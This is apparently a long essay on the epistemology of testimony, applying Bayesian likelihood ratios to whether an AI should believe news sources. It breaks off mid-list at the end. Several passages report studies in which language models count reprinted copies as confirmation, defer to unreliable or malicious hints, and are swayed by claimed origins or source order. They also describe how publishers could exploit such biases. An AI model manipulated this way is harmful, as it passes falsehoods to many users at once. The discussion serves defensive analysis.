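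Non-reductionists can reply that the evidence need not be part of the justification. A working alarm keeps a sleeping family safe even if nobody has tested it or reasoned from its silence. Similarly, non-reductionists can say that the hearer's monitoring has to work, but the hearer doesn't have to know that it does. Reductionists want the hearer to have grounds for thinking that it works. This difference matters more to a theory of justification than to a hearer looking for a rule, because both sides would tell the hearer to watch for the same signs.

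Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues from psychology that people can't help forming beliefs from testimony partly on the basis of their memories, concepts and other beliefs, and that this is a strong reason to modify or reject anti-reductionism. If he is right, nobody believes something merely because someone said it. But a belief can have more support than it needs, and Burge allows that experience sometimes just reinforces an entitlement the hearer already has. So Smith's observation counts heavily against the idea that people form beliefs from testimony alone, but less heavily against the idea that testimony alone could justify a belief.

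The better a monitor is, the more evidence its silence provides. Herbert reports that in Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's review of 384 research samples, people's success at telling lies from truths in real time stayed within a few points of 50%. Half the statements in these experiments are usually true, so guessing would do about as well. Timothy Levine and colleagues set the proportion of honest statements at 25%, 50% or 75% and found that accuracy rose with that proportion. This is because people lean towards believing what they hear.

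Herbert argues from this that monitoring shouldn't be required at all. If the goal is to form mostly true beliefs, and speakers are mostly honest, blind trust is enough. Suppose that 90 of every 100 statements are true. Someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time. Someone who monitors, and rejects 3 of the 10 false statements but also 9 of the true ones, is right about 81 of the 88 statements they believe, or 92%. This person is slightly more accurate but misses nine true statements. Herbert adds that where honesty is too rare for blind trust to work, monitoring fails as well.

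This last step holds only for poor monitors. Monitoring adds little among honest neighbours, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose 30 of every 100 claims on a network of partisan sites are true. A reader with good background knowledge recognises 60 of the 70 false claims and wrongly rejects 3 of the true ones. The reader then believes 27 truths and 10 falsehoods, so 73% of the claims they believe are true, compared with 30% under blind trust. Herbert acknowledges that the lie-detection studies tested people's reading of voices and fidgeting, not whether they notice conflicts with what they already know. His case that speakers are mostly honest also rests on social norms that punish lying. Those norms do not prevent honest mistakes and may not restrain an anonymous publisher whom nobody can shame.

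### Views in between

*On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce, 2022) describes the dilemma that has led some philosophers to look for a compromise. If hearers always need evidence beyond testimony, it is too hard for children and tourists to learn from what people tell them. If they never need it, it is too easy for a detective to gain knowledge from an evasive witness.

Lackey's answer, presented in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006) and a later book, gives both parties a share of the work:

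- The hearer must have some positive reasons that do not come from testimony. They need only be strong enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational.
- The speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter, whether or not the hearer can prove it.
- As on the other views, the hearer must have no undefeated defeater.

Palermos, in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, calls this account dualist because justification from testimony depends partly on perception, memory and inference but does not reduce to them. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions has modest reasons for trust, such as the stranger's apparent familiarity with the street, and the stranger's actual reliability supplies the rest of the justification. Sam has no such reasons and should not believe the diary, even though its author is reliable. Lackey cites studies suggesting that young children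 can appreciate positive reasons for trust, so a low requirement may not exclude them.

The view fits the examples well, but some will find it hard to accept that two people can reason equally well and only one of them have a justified belief. This could happen if two travellers asked equally friendly strangers for directions and one of the strangers happened to be unreliable. That result makes sense if justification is meant to tie beliefs to the truth, but much less sense if it is meant to measure how responsibly someone has reasoned. A hearer can try to find out whether a source is reliable, but can't simply follow an instruction to believe only reliable sources. The "not irrational" requirement also leaves it unclear how little evidence is enough.

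John Greco divides the cases differently, by what the exchange does for a community. A detective questioning a witness, or a recruiter asking about an applicant's experience, is deciding whether new information should enter the community. Greco calls this gatekeeping and thinks it requires evidence. When a teacher tells pupils that France is in Europe, or a parent tells a child there is milk in the fridge, they distribute information the community already has, and the hearer may simply accept it.

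Greco's distinction explains why people expect more of detectives than of pupils. But Croce objects that Greco does not say clearly where a community ends. If the detective and the witness belong to the same city, the witness is distributing what a member already knows. If the teacher counts as an outsider to the class, every geography lesson counts as gatekeeping. The objection makes the distinction a weaker rule, because hearers could redraw the community to get whichever answer suited them.

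### When a mistake would be costly

*Looking Beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism*, in the journal *Episteme*, argues that hearers lose their presumptive right to believe a claim when the practical risk of its being false is high, and that they then need positive reasons to believe it. Suppose a diner asks a stranger at the next table whether the soup contains peanuts, and the stranger says no. The diner can take the stranger's word for it if he merely dislikes peanuts, but should ask the cook if he has a severe allergy.

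Almost everyone would agree that the allergic diner should check before eating the soup. But under the high-stakes exception, only the other diner may believe that it contains no peanuts, which is odd because both have exactly the same evidence. A defender of ordinary default trust can say instead that both may believe it, but the allergic diner should not act on that belief without checking. This view keeps justification tied to the truth, and a non-reductionist can adopt it without giving up Presumptive Right. The high-stakes exception is simpler to follow, however, because nobody has to believe that the soup is safe while refusing to eat it.

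The views give these verdicts on the sports reporter, the stranger with last night's score, the anonymous blogger and the allergic diner, assuming in each case that the hearer has noticed no reason for doubt:

| View | Friend who is a reliable sports reporter | Stranger with the score | Anonymous blogger | Stranger telling an allergic diner that the soup is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reductionism | Believe | Believe only with evidence that the stranger knows the score | Do not believe without evidence of competence | Ask for stronger evidence |
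| Default trust | Believe | Believe | Believe, unless background knowledge supplies a defeater | May believe, but should check before eating |
| Default trust with monitoring | Believe while staying alert | Believe while staying alert | Believe only if the hearer would notice signs of unreliability | May believe while staying alert, but should check before eating |
| Lackey's mixed view | Believe | Justified if the hearer has modest reasons and the stranger is reliable | Not justified without modest reasons, even if the blogger is reliable | Justified on the same terms as the score, but should check before eating |
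| Default trust with a high-stakes exception | Believe | Believe | Believe if little depends on it | Do not believe without positive reasons |

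## How much a report should change a belief

The philosophical views address whether a hearer may believe a report, but not how confident the hearer should be. A voter who reads that the county candidate opposed the flood bond might reasonably become more confident that this is true without being sure. Bayesian epistemologists offer a way to work out how much confidence should rise. They call a degree of belief a credence and give it a number between 0 and 1. A hearer with a credence of 0.2 in a claim thinks it has one chance in five of being true.

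### The rule

When a report arrives, the hearer should update as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The prior odds are the hearer's odds before the report, and they reflect everything else the hearer knows, such as how the candidate's party voted. The posterior odds are the hearer's odds after the report. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if the claim were false. The credence equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

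Suppose an AI starts with a credence of 0.2 that a candidate voted against a bond, which is prior odds of 0.25. It then reads the claim on a site that would print it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a credence of about 0.69.

The figure is no higher, even for such an accurate site, because most claims like this one are false. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 such claims are true. The site would print 180 of those and 80 of the 800 false ones, so 180 of the 260 claims it printed, or 69%, would be true. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* finds both parts of this reasoning in Hume, who wanted hearers to consider how likely the event was beforehand and how well such reports match the facts. Hume combined the two by subtracting the weaker evidence from the stronger, a method the paper rejects as untenable.

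The rule also works when sources disagree. If an equally accurate paper reports that the candidate voted for the bond, its report has a ratio of 1/9 and the credence goes back to 0.2. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that a default right to believe speakers doesn't help in such cases, because the hearer can't believe both sides.

### Independent reports and copies

Suppose a second paper also sent a reporter to the meeting and also says the candidate voted against the bond. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the AI multiplies the odds by 9 again, which raises them to 20.25 and the credence to about 0.95. The papers are independent if, given how the candidate actually voted, one paper's report does not make the other's more likely.

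The four sites that repeat the first article would have carried it whether or not the story was true, so the credence stays at 0.69. An AI that mistook all five articles for independent reports would end up with a credence above 0.9999.

Goldman proves the general point. When a leader and a follower both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the leader's own ratio multiplied by this fraction:

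P(follower believes it, given that the leader does and it is true) ÷ P(follower believes it, given that the leader does and it is false)

A disciple who accepts whatever a guru says will agree with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 and the disciple's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for a disciple who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the percentage is the same in both cases. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is less likely to agree when the first is wrong. This is true of a second eyewitness, and of a colleague who examines the first person's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

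David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote about Martians) objects in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions are not worthless in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey has a similar complaint, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* tries to answer with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he copies blindly, his agreement is worthless. But if Beth is right five times in six, and Chad checks her work, catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer, then their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 83% to 91%. Lackey adds that Chad might not check the answer but might first consider whether Beth is good at logic, in which case his copying would be some evidence that she is.

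Barnett's solution is to ask whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's if he was certain to agree with her, but it can add something if he might have found a mistake or decided she was unreliable. This seems right, and Goldman's result still holds for followers who are indifferent to the truth. An editor who calls the county clerk before reprinting the story therefore adds some evidence, while a site that automatically republishes a feed doesn't.

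Sources can also duplicate one another without copying. Barnett imagines millions of people who all judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Even if these people have never met, their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which may provide much less independent information than their number suggests if they share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool.

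Most real sources are partly dependent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal spread. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then k estimates are worth

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.

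An AI can also discount repeated reports too much, because counting a source once is exactly right only if its later reports add nothing to the first. Shao and colleagues gave several models sets of yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source only once. When the errors in a source's three reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers were further from the correct probability than when they weren't given it.

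Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. That figure is pushed down by the many copies missing from the sample and pushed up by shared login pages and other standard text, which made up about a fifth of the matches they examined. Their software recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. The AI in the county example can spot the four copies because their wording is identical. It would have had much more trouble if the sites had used a chatbot to rewrite the story.

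To test whether models treat copies as confirmation, the same researchers showed them false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three identical reports from different outlets. Telling phi4 that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three copies, but none when told that the copies had one source. These are not the latest models. The researchers also told Gemini about the shared source, so the result doesn't show that it could have discovered the copying unaided.

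### When the hearer does not know what kind of source it is

The figures of 90% and 10% apply only if the AI knows how accurate the site is. Suppose that 30% of pages like this one are planted, meaning that whoever runs them would print the claim whether or not it was true. The other 70% are as accurate as before. If the claim is true, the chance that the page prints it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.93. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.37. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.5, so the report raises the AI's probability that the claim is true from 0.2 to only 0.39.

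| Share of such pages that are planted | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance of the report if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence after one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Planted pages greatly increase how often the AI will see a false claim but hardly change how often it will see a true one, so even a minority of them can remove most of a report's value as evidence.

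The calculation is a case of a model that Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, devised for scientific instruments that may be broken. A reliable instrument accurately reports the evidence, which may itself mislead, while an unreliable one gives a positive reading at random. After one positive report, the credence should be

h(pr + a(1 − r)) ÷ [(hp + (1 − h)q)r + a(1 − r)]

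where

- h is the prior credence in the claim (0.2 in the example);
- r is the probability that the source is reliable (0.7);
- p and q are the probabilities that the evidence points to the claim when it is true (0.9) and when it is false (0.1); and
- a is the probability that an unreliable source would report the claim anyway. A planted page is the extreme case, with a equal to 1.

The hearer in this model is unsure about both the claim and the source, so a report changes its opinion of both. A genuine page would print this unlikely claim only 26% of the time, whereas a planted one always would. So after reading the article, the AI should raise its probability that the page is planted from 30% to 62%. If a second, unrelated page of the same kind agrees, the AI's credence in the claim should rise to 61%, and its probability that the first page is planted should fall to 51%. Madsen, who has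 compared the model with how people actually revise their trust, calls this fall and recovery of trust in a source U-shaped.

The recovery depends on the pages being unrelated. If both belong to one network, so that either both are planted or neither is, the second report raises the credence only to 0.41, and further reports from that network could never raise it above 0.45.

Agreement between independent sources is the strongest evidence when they would be unlikely to hit on the claim by chance. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose a witness is equally likely to know who committed a theft or to be naming a suspect at random. One witness's accusation is 75% likely to be right if there are two equally likely suspects, and about 50% likely if there are a hundred. If two independent witnesses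 name the same person, the accusation is 90% likely to be right with two suspects and 99% likely with a hundred, because two people guessing among a hundred names would rarely agree. The reasoning fails if someone has told both witnesses whom to name.

This does not explain where the 30% comes from. An AI that starts with a rough guess about a site's reliability may not improve it much by reading more of the site. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) simulated this kind of learning in *Formal models of source reliability*. They gave artificial hearers ten reports from one source and had them revise their trust according to how well each report fitted what they already believed. These hearers were hardly more accurate than one that never revised its trust, and none of them discovered when a source was consistently lying. In one of the models, a hearer who starts out thinking that the source is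 as likely to be wrong as right can learn nothing from it.

So the AI needs outside information about the source, such as past stories later shown to be true or false. Even then, it has to decide which stories to count. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* points out that a report belongs to many classes with different rates of accuracy, and that a detailed enough description fits only that report. The county article is local news, an article from a site with no named staff, and a claim about a candidate before an election. The last two classes seem more relevant than the first, but choosing them takes some knowledge of why people publish false stories, which the formula can't provide.

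### The philosophical dispute in numbers

Reductionists and non-reductionists can be seen as disagreeing about what likelihood ratio to give a source they have no evidence about. A reductionist starts at 1, which leaves the credence unchanged, and raises the ratio only when there are positive reasons to. A non-reductionist starts above 1 and lowers the ratio if a defeater appears.

Stating the dispute in terms of likelihood ratios causes some trouble for both sides. Raising a credence from 0.2 to above 0.5 takes a ratio of more than 4, and raising it above 0.9 takes more than 36. No moderate default ratio could justify belief in every claim, so the non-reductionist has to say that a low prior can act as a defeater. The reductionist has trouble explaining how agreement between many reports can support a claim. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston,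 2021) describes proofs that under certain conditions such agreement can't make a claim more probable. The simplest case is a group of independent sources that each have a ratio of 1, because their combined ratio is also 1. If twenty strangers separately warned a driver that a bridge was down, a reductionist who gave each of them a ratio of exactly 1 would have to ignore them all.

In practice, reductionists such as Fricker let hearers use what they know about people, and that knowledge is enough to give the strangers a ratio above 1. The two sides may then agree on the ratio and disagree only about what entitles the hearer to use it.

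Some philosophers would reject the translation altogether because they deny that testimony justifies belief by being evidence. Moran, for example, holds that speakers take responsibility for what they tell people, a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Assurance View. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there even if they didn't mean to leave it, but people can only give an assurance intentionally. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the speaker's words as evidence, as it would for the fingerprint, and leaves out the assurance.

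The usual objection involves an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows the friend as well as you do, overhears. Only you received the assurance, yet Evelyn seems just as justified in believing that the shop is open. The likelihood ratio is the same for both of you, which I think is the right result for deciding how probable the claim is. The assurance may still matter in other ways, such as by giving you a right to complain if the shop is shut.

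### Claims that cost the source something

People tend to believe a source that says something against its own interests, and the likelihood ratio explains why. Suppose that the bond was popular and that the candidate's own campaign admits on its site that the candidate voted against it. A campaign might admit such a vote 30% of the time if it happened, but invent one only 1% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is 30, which raises the credence from 0.2 to 0.88. An opponent might publish the same claim 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. That ratio is only 1.9, which raises the credence from 0.2 to 0.32.

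A statement that harms the speaker is stronger evidence only if the prospect of harm discourages false statements more than true ones. If it made both a third as likely, the ratio of their probabilities would not change. It usually discourages false statements more, because someone may admit an embarrassing truth out of honesty or fear of exposure but has little reason to invent an embarrassing falsehood. It does much less to prevent sincere mistakes.

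Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. If the companies' interests explain the gap, an unfavourable result from a company's own study deserves particular attention. But the percentages alone don't give a likelihood ratio, because they don't show how many of the drugs were any good. Companies might also have chosen to test more promising drugs.

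The argument fails when the person hurt by the statement did not make it. If the unknown site claims that the candidate admitted the vote, a false quotation loses the candidate votes but may not hurt the site at all. Suppose that 30% of such pages are planted and would invent the admission, while the rest quote the campaign accurately. The ratio then drops from 30 to about 1.7, and the credence from 0.88 to 0.29. An AI should therefore confirm the quotation before giving it any extra weight. Models can be misled this way, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed origin changes how much weight they give to evidence even when nothing authenticates it.

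A statement can also seem to hurt its source when it doesn't. Someone who begins an anonymous account with "as a lifelong supporter, I'm sorry to say" loses nothing if they never supported the candidate. A campaign may happily admit the vote if the bond was unpopular in the district. A company might volunteer a small fault in its product so that customers will believe its larger claims. Before raising the ratio, the AI needs some reason to think the source would lose by making the statement and knew it.

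### Credence and the decision to assert

A credence of 0.69 doesn't settle whether the AI should tell the user that the candidate voted against the bond. That also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a correct assertion brings a benefit B compared with saying nothing, and a false one brings a cost C, asserting is worthwhile on average only when the credence is above

C ÷ (B + C)

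If a false answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.67, so a credence of 0.69 is just enough. If the answer will reach thousands of people on the eve of the election, a false one might do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is then 0.9, so the AI should not make the claim based on one article, but could make it after a second independent report had raised its credence to 0.95. The threshold changes even though the evidence and the credence after one article are the same. For the same reason, the allergic diner can think the soup is probably safe and still be right not to eat it.

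A model can also seem gullible because it has to choose between "true" and "false". When Metales and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro only those two answers, it accepted 64% of the false claims about invented people on the basis of a single report. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% and was unsure about the rest.

A threshold is useful only if the credences are accurate, meaning that about nine in ten claims held at 0.9 are true. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence of varying strength, including the same answers attributed to authoritative sources or to anonymous posts. Stronger evidence made the models state higher confidence but did not always make them more accurate. Both models are now old, but a system with the same fault would pass a threshold of 0.9 more often than it should, especially when a source merely looked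 authoritative.

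## Whether an AI may take sources at their word

Philosophers developed the arguments for and against default trust with human listeners in mind. An AI answering the question about the flood bond can check far more than a voter can, but it has never seen a county meeting, and it loses nothing if it is wrong. Where this report applies an argument to AI without naming a source, the reasoning is the report's own.

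Some researchers would reject the question because they think language models form no beliefs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue this in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where they describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which true and false continuations come from the same probability distribution. By contrast, *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that because models reliably answer questions such as what the capital of France is, it is natural to say that they know the answer, and that whoever knows something believes it. Critics will deny that reliable answers amount to knowledge.

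A developer can leave the dispute between reductionists and their opponents open. Somebody still has to decide how a system turns sources into answers, and some methods produce more true answers than others. Whether a machine can make assertions doesn't matter here either, because, as *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out, the dispute is about what must be true of hearers, not speakers.

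### The cost of checking

Trusting sources by default is attractive partly because people have no time to check what they hear. A voter might need an evening to find the minutes of a county meeting and learn who owns a news site that covered it. An AI can run dozens of searches while the voter reads the article, so lack of time doesn't excuse it from checking.

But searching mostly turns up more testimony. If the county never put its minutes online, searching won't reveal how the candidate voted. A search can also fail while appearing to succeed. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* gives as examples an out-of-date index, a passage cut off halfway through a record, and a text that resembles the answer only in its wording.

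A check is also worth little if it repeats the original mistake. The same paper proposes measuring what share of a system's errors its checker also makes. Suppose an AI gets 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong and a second AI reviews them all. If the reviewer repeats 80 of the mistakes, it can catch at most 20. If it repeats only 10, it can catch up to 90. Two models that learned from the same text may well be closer to the first case. The effort of checking is therefore a much weaker reason to take a source at its word where independent records exist than where they don't.

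### Training in place of nature

Reid's argument relies on dispositions that people have by nature. A language model has no such inheritance, so training would have to replace it.

Burge's theory helps specify what the training would have to achieve. As Graham explains it, people are entitled to rely on a way of forming beliefs if it is reliable in normal conditions, roughly the conditions that explain how it developed. For understanding speech, these include the evolution of language and the childhood in which a person learned to talk. People remain entitled to rely on it even among habitual liars, as long as they have no reason to think that conditions have changed. An AI's normal conditions would be its training data and the rewards that shaped its answers.

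Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that gave famous people aliases, for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two meaningless strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers to questions elsewhere in the data, such as what xyz did, and statements with the other never did. When the researchers trained the model on new statements, it made more use of those with the reliable string. The effect was small but grew with model size. In a more direct test, however, the model learned more from statements with a new string than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers were unsure why.

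Training can also make a model defer to sources indiscriminately. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. Hints from all three made the models more likely to choose the suggested answer. The professor had the most influence, and the dog had about as much as the friend.

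On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant factor, which one can compare with the likelihood ratio the source deserves. If a question has four options, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, the ratio should be

3r ÷ (1 − r)

This gives 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 1 for a source that does no better than chance, and 0 for one that is always wrong. Yet the two models that took this test raised the odds substantially even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. They still raised the odds slightly when the hint came from someone openly malicious. In a separate experiment, a toy model rewarded equally for following a useful source and a useless one learned to defer to both, though more to the useful one.

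Larger models may do better. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a source's wrong answer as the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%. The rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude and from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma, while GPT-5.4's rate changed comparatively little. These results don't establish which model is right, because following a source described as 90% reliable may be sensible.

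The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for following any passage it receives teaches something different from rewarding it for rejecting misleading ones. A model that switches its answer to match a correct new source may just have become easier to persuade. The survey therefore suggests testing each question with both a verified update and a plausible false one, and counting both correct and incorrect switches.

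Training can stand in for Reid's natural endowment only if it rewarded accuracy and the web still resembles the one the model trained on. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* warns that dense propaganda can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of careful measurement, and that feedback from human raters may teach it what raters like instead of what is true. Even a well-trained model may stop learning once it is in use. In Reid's account, children become less credulous as they discover that people lie, but a user's correction to a chatbot usually doesn't carry over to the next user.

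### Text without a rational author

Burge's argument has a different weakness, which is that it takes any intelligible message as a sign of a rational source. If language models write without thinking, a fluent article is no longer a sign of thought. Even if they do think, the article may serve the purposes of whoever wrote the prompt. Burge lets a hearer presume sincerity when there is no sign of special interests, but a partisan publisher can have a model write forty neutral-sounding articles that show no such sign.

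The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that readers want to engage with the mind behind the words, and that a language model's text has none. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. On this view, a newspaper that publishes automated election results under its own name can give readers a reason to believe them, but an anonymous site running the same software can't.

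Responsibility is useful evidence, because someone who has to answer for mistakes has a motive to prevent them, but requiring it seems too strict. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997) compares a man who learns the time from a woman called Mary with one who reads it off a clock, and finds the two processes alike in many ways. Someone who found an old clock in a field and saw it agree with the sun for a month would have good reason to rely on it, whoever made it. Machine-written text, including another AI's summary of the county article, can become credible in the same way, by proving accurate. But Burge's presumption, which was supposed to hold before anyone had tested the source, doesn't apply to such text.

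How much this matters depends on where the AI is reading. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles, so a human author is still a good guess for news in general. The exception is the networks of fake local sites, where computers produced nearly everything.

### A hearer with nothing but testimony

Strict reductionism is also hard for an AI to satisfy, because it demands reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and a model trained on text has very few. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* recounts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages but can't observe either island. If one of them reported a storm, the octopus could compare the report with other messages but couldn't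 look at the sky to check it.

Current systems can check more than the octopus can. They can verify sums, code and proofs, and many can examine photographs. Developers also train models against proof checkers and software tests, whose results don't depend on anyone's word. But these checks can't establish how a candidate voted, who owns a website or whether county clerks keep honest minutes. A strictly reductionist AI could accept the article's multiplication but almost none of its news, and would have to suspend judgement even on whether Paris is the capital of France.

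A rule with that result is useless to an AI whose job is to answer questions. The alternative is to let testimony support other testimony, as Fricker does for adults. This can work if three conditions hold.

The AI has to start with a little trust. Suppose it gives twenty independent sources a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 each. If they all support a claim, they multiply its odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and raise the AI's credence from 0.2 to 0.91. If the AI gave each source a ratio of exactly 1, it would learn nothing from their agreement.

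The support for a source also must not depend on that source. A site's "About us" page can't establish that the site is honest, but a state's register of companies can help show who owns it. Finally, the AI must be able to test some things directly, such as whether a site gets its sums right, quotes published documents accurately and gives dates that match the days of the week. Passing these tests proves little about the vote, but failing them is a reason to doubt the site.

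*Trust and Testimonial Arrogance in the Digital Era* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2025) argues that people online need evidence about their own ability to judge credibility, as well as evidence about the source. People can seldom collect much evidence about their own judgment, but a developer can test a model on 10,000 claims that were later confirmed or refuted and count its mistakes.

The resulting reasons would belong to the developer, and the model might be unable to state them. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models lack reflective justification but reliably pass on information that others have justified. This is a problem for a reductionist who wants the hearer to possess the reasons, but less of one for Burge's side, since an entitlement doesn't require the hearer to have them. Whether the model or its developer holds the evidence matters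 little to a user who wants true answers.

### One policy for millions of conversations

Prijić-Samaržija also argues more broadly that reductionists and non-reductionists should now both ask for evidence before believing online sources. Non-reductionists have always accepted that doubtful circumstances call for evidence, and such circumstances have become the norm online, where sources are often anonymous and propaganda looks like information.

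The premise is plausible for anonymous posts and unfamiliar news sites. But court databases are online too, and a standard set for the average web page would be too strict for them and perhaps too lenient for anonymous posts.

An AI intermediary has three further reasons for caution. The arguments are the author's own, although the sources named supply some of the evidence.

One problem is that an AI's errors are correlated. Suppose 1,000 voters each judge the county article for themselves, and each has an independent 30% chance of getting the vote wrong. About 300 will be mistaken, but the majority will almost certainly be right, and neighbours can correct one another. If all 1,000 ask the same AI, which has a 30% chance of being wrong, the average number of mistaken voters is still 300, but there is now a 30% chance that all of them are wrong. In practice, answers vary somewhat between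 conversations, and a developer can correct a shared mistake for everyone at once. But someone has to notice it first, and Marchal and colleagues worry that human review will decline as AI takes over more of this work.

Another reason is that publishers can adapt to a policy once they know it. Suppose a false machine-written page costs a dollar to publish, 5,000 people ask the AI about its subject, and the AI believes such pages 80% of the time. The page will deceive 4,000 people on average, for a fortieth of a cent each. More such pages will appear, and each one will make honest reports that look like it weaker evidence. So a developer who measured the web's accuracy before announcing a policy of default trust would overestimate how well the policy would work.

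Publishers can manipulate an AI with a stricter policy too. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models preferred information from institutions, but that repeating a claim from weaker sources could reverse this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that Llama models favoured whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often favoured the last. These models are old, but publishers could exploit any similar bias in a new one. Keeping the policy secret might slow them down, but it would also prevent users from judging it. An AI can more safely rely on signs that are hard to fake, such as years of articles that other people have checked.

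The third reason is that the user bears the risk. A diner who believes a stranger about the soup risks his own health, and he knows whether he has an allergy. An AI often doesn't know whether its user has one. Suppose one in fifty people who ask whether a dish is free of peanuts has a severe allergy. For that person, a false yes does 100 times as much harm as a correct yes does good. For everyone else, the harm and the good are equal. The average harm is then (49 × 1 + 100) ÷ 50, or 2.98 times the benefit, so the AI should say yes only if its credence that the dish is peanut-free is above 2.98 ÷ 3.98, or about 0.75. That threshold is stricter than most users need, which is 0.5, and much too lax for the person with the allergy, who needs 0.99. Prijić-Samaržija's principle that evidence should match the severity of the risk is sound, but to follow it the AI would have to ask about allergies.

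### What a strict AI would miss

Prijić-Samaržija accepts Reid's point that people would know far less without testimony. An AI that demanded a good track record from every source would lose some of the most valuable testimony.

Requiring confirmation fails most clearly when there is only one witness. If a night-shift worker is the only person to see water coming through a flood wall, nobody can confirm the report until it is too late to be useful. Breaking news is similar, because somebody has to report an event first. A new local paper with two reporters has no track record, and if AI systems ignore it until it has one, it may never find enough readers to survive. Strictness would also encourage secrecy, because a county could keep an embarrassing vote out of the AI's answers by no longer publishing its minutes, even if several residents had watched the vote.

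These omissions are also correlated. A witness ignored by one editor can try another, but every copy of a model is likely to ignore the same person.

High stakes can justify a less strict standard. If a true flood warning does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the AI should pass it on at any credence above 0.1. The county site's article has a credence of 0.39 even if 30% of such pages are planted, so it would be well above that threshold if it were about a failing flood wall. Passing on a report as unconfirmed also avoids much of the loss without treating the report as true.

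### Three candidate policies

A developer could have an AI trust every source by default while watching for reasons to doubt it, require positive reasons to trust each source, or apply a different default to each class of source. Under the last policy, the AI would believe the minutes of any county clerk unless it had a reason to doubt them, but would need evidence that an unfamiliar news site was reliable before believing it.

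An invented example shows how these policies trade truths against errors. Suppose the AI meets 1,000 claims:

- 600 come from recognised institutions and are 95% true. The AI has evidence about the particular source for 400 of them.
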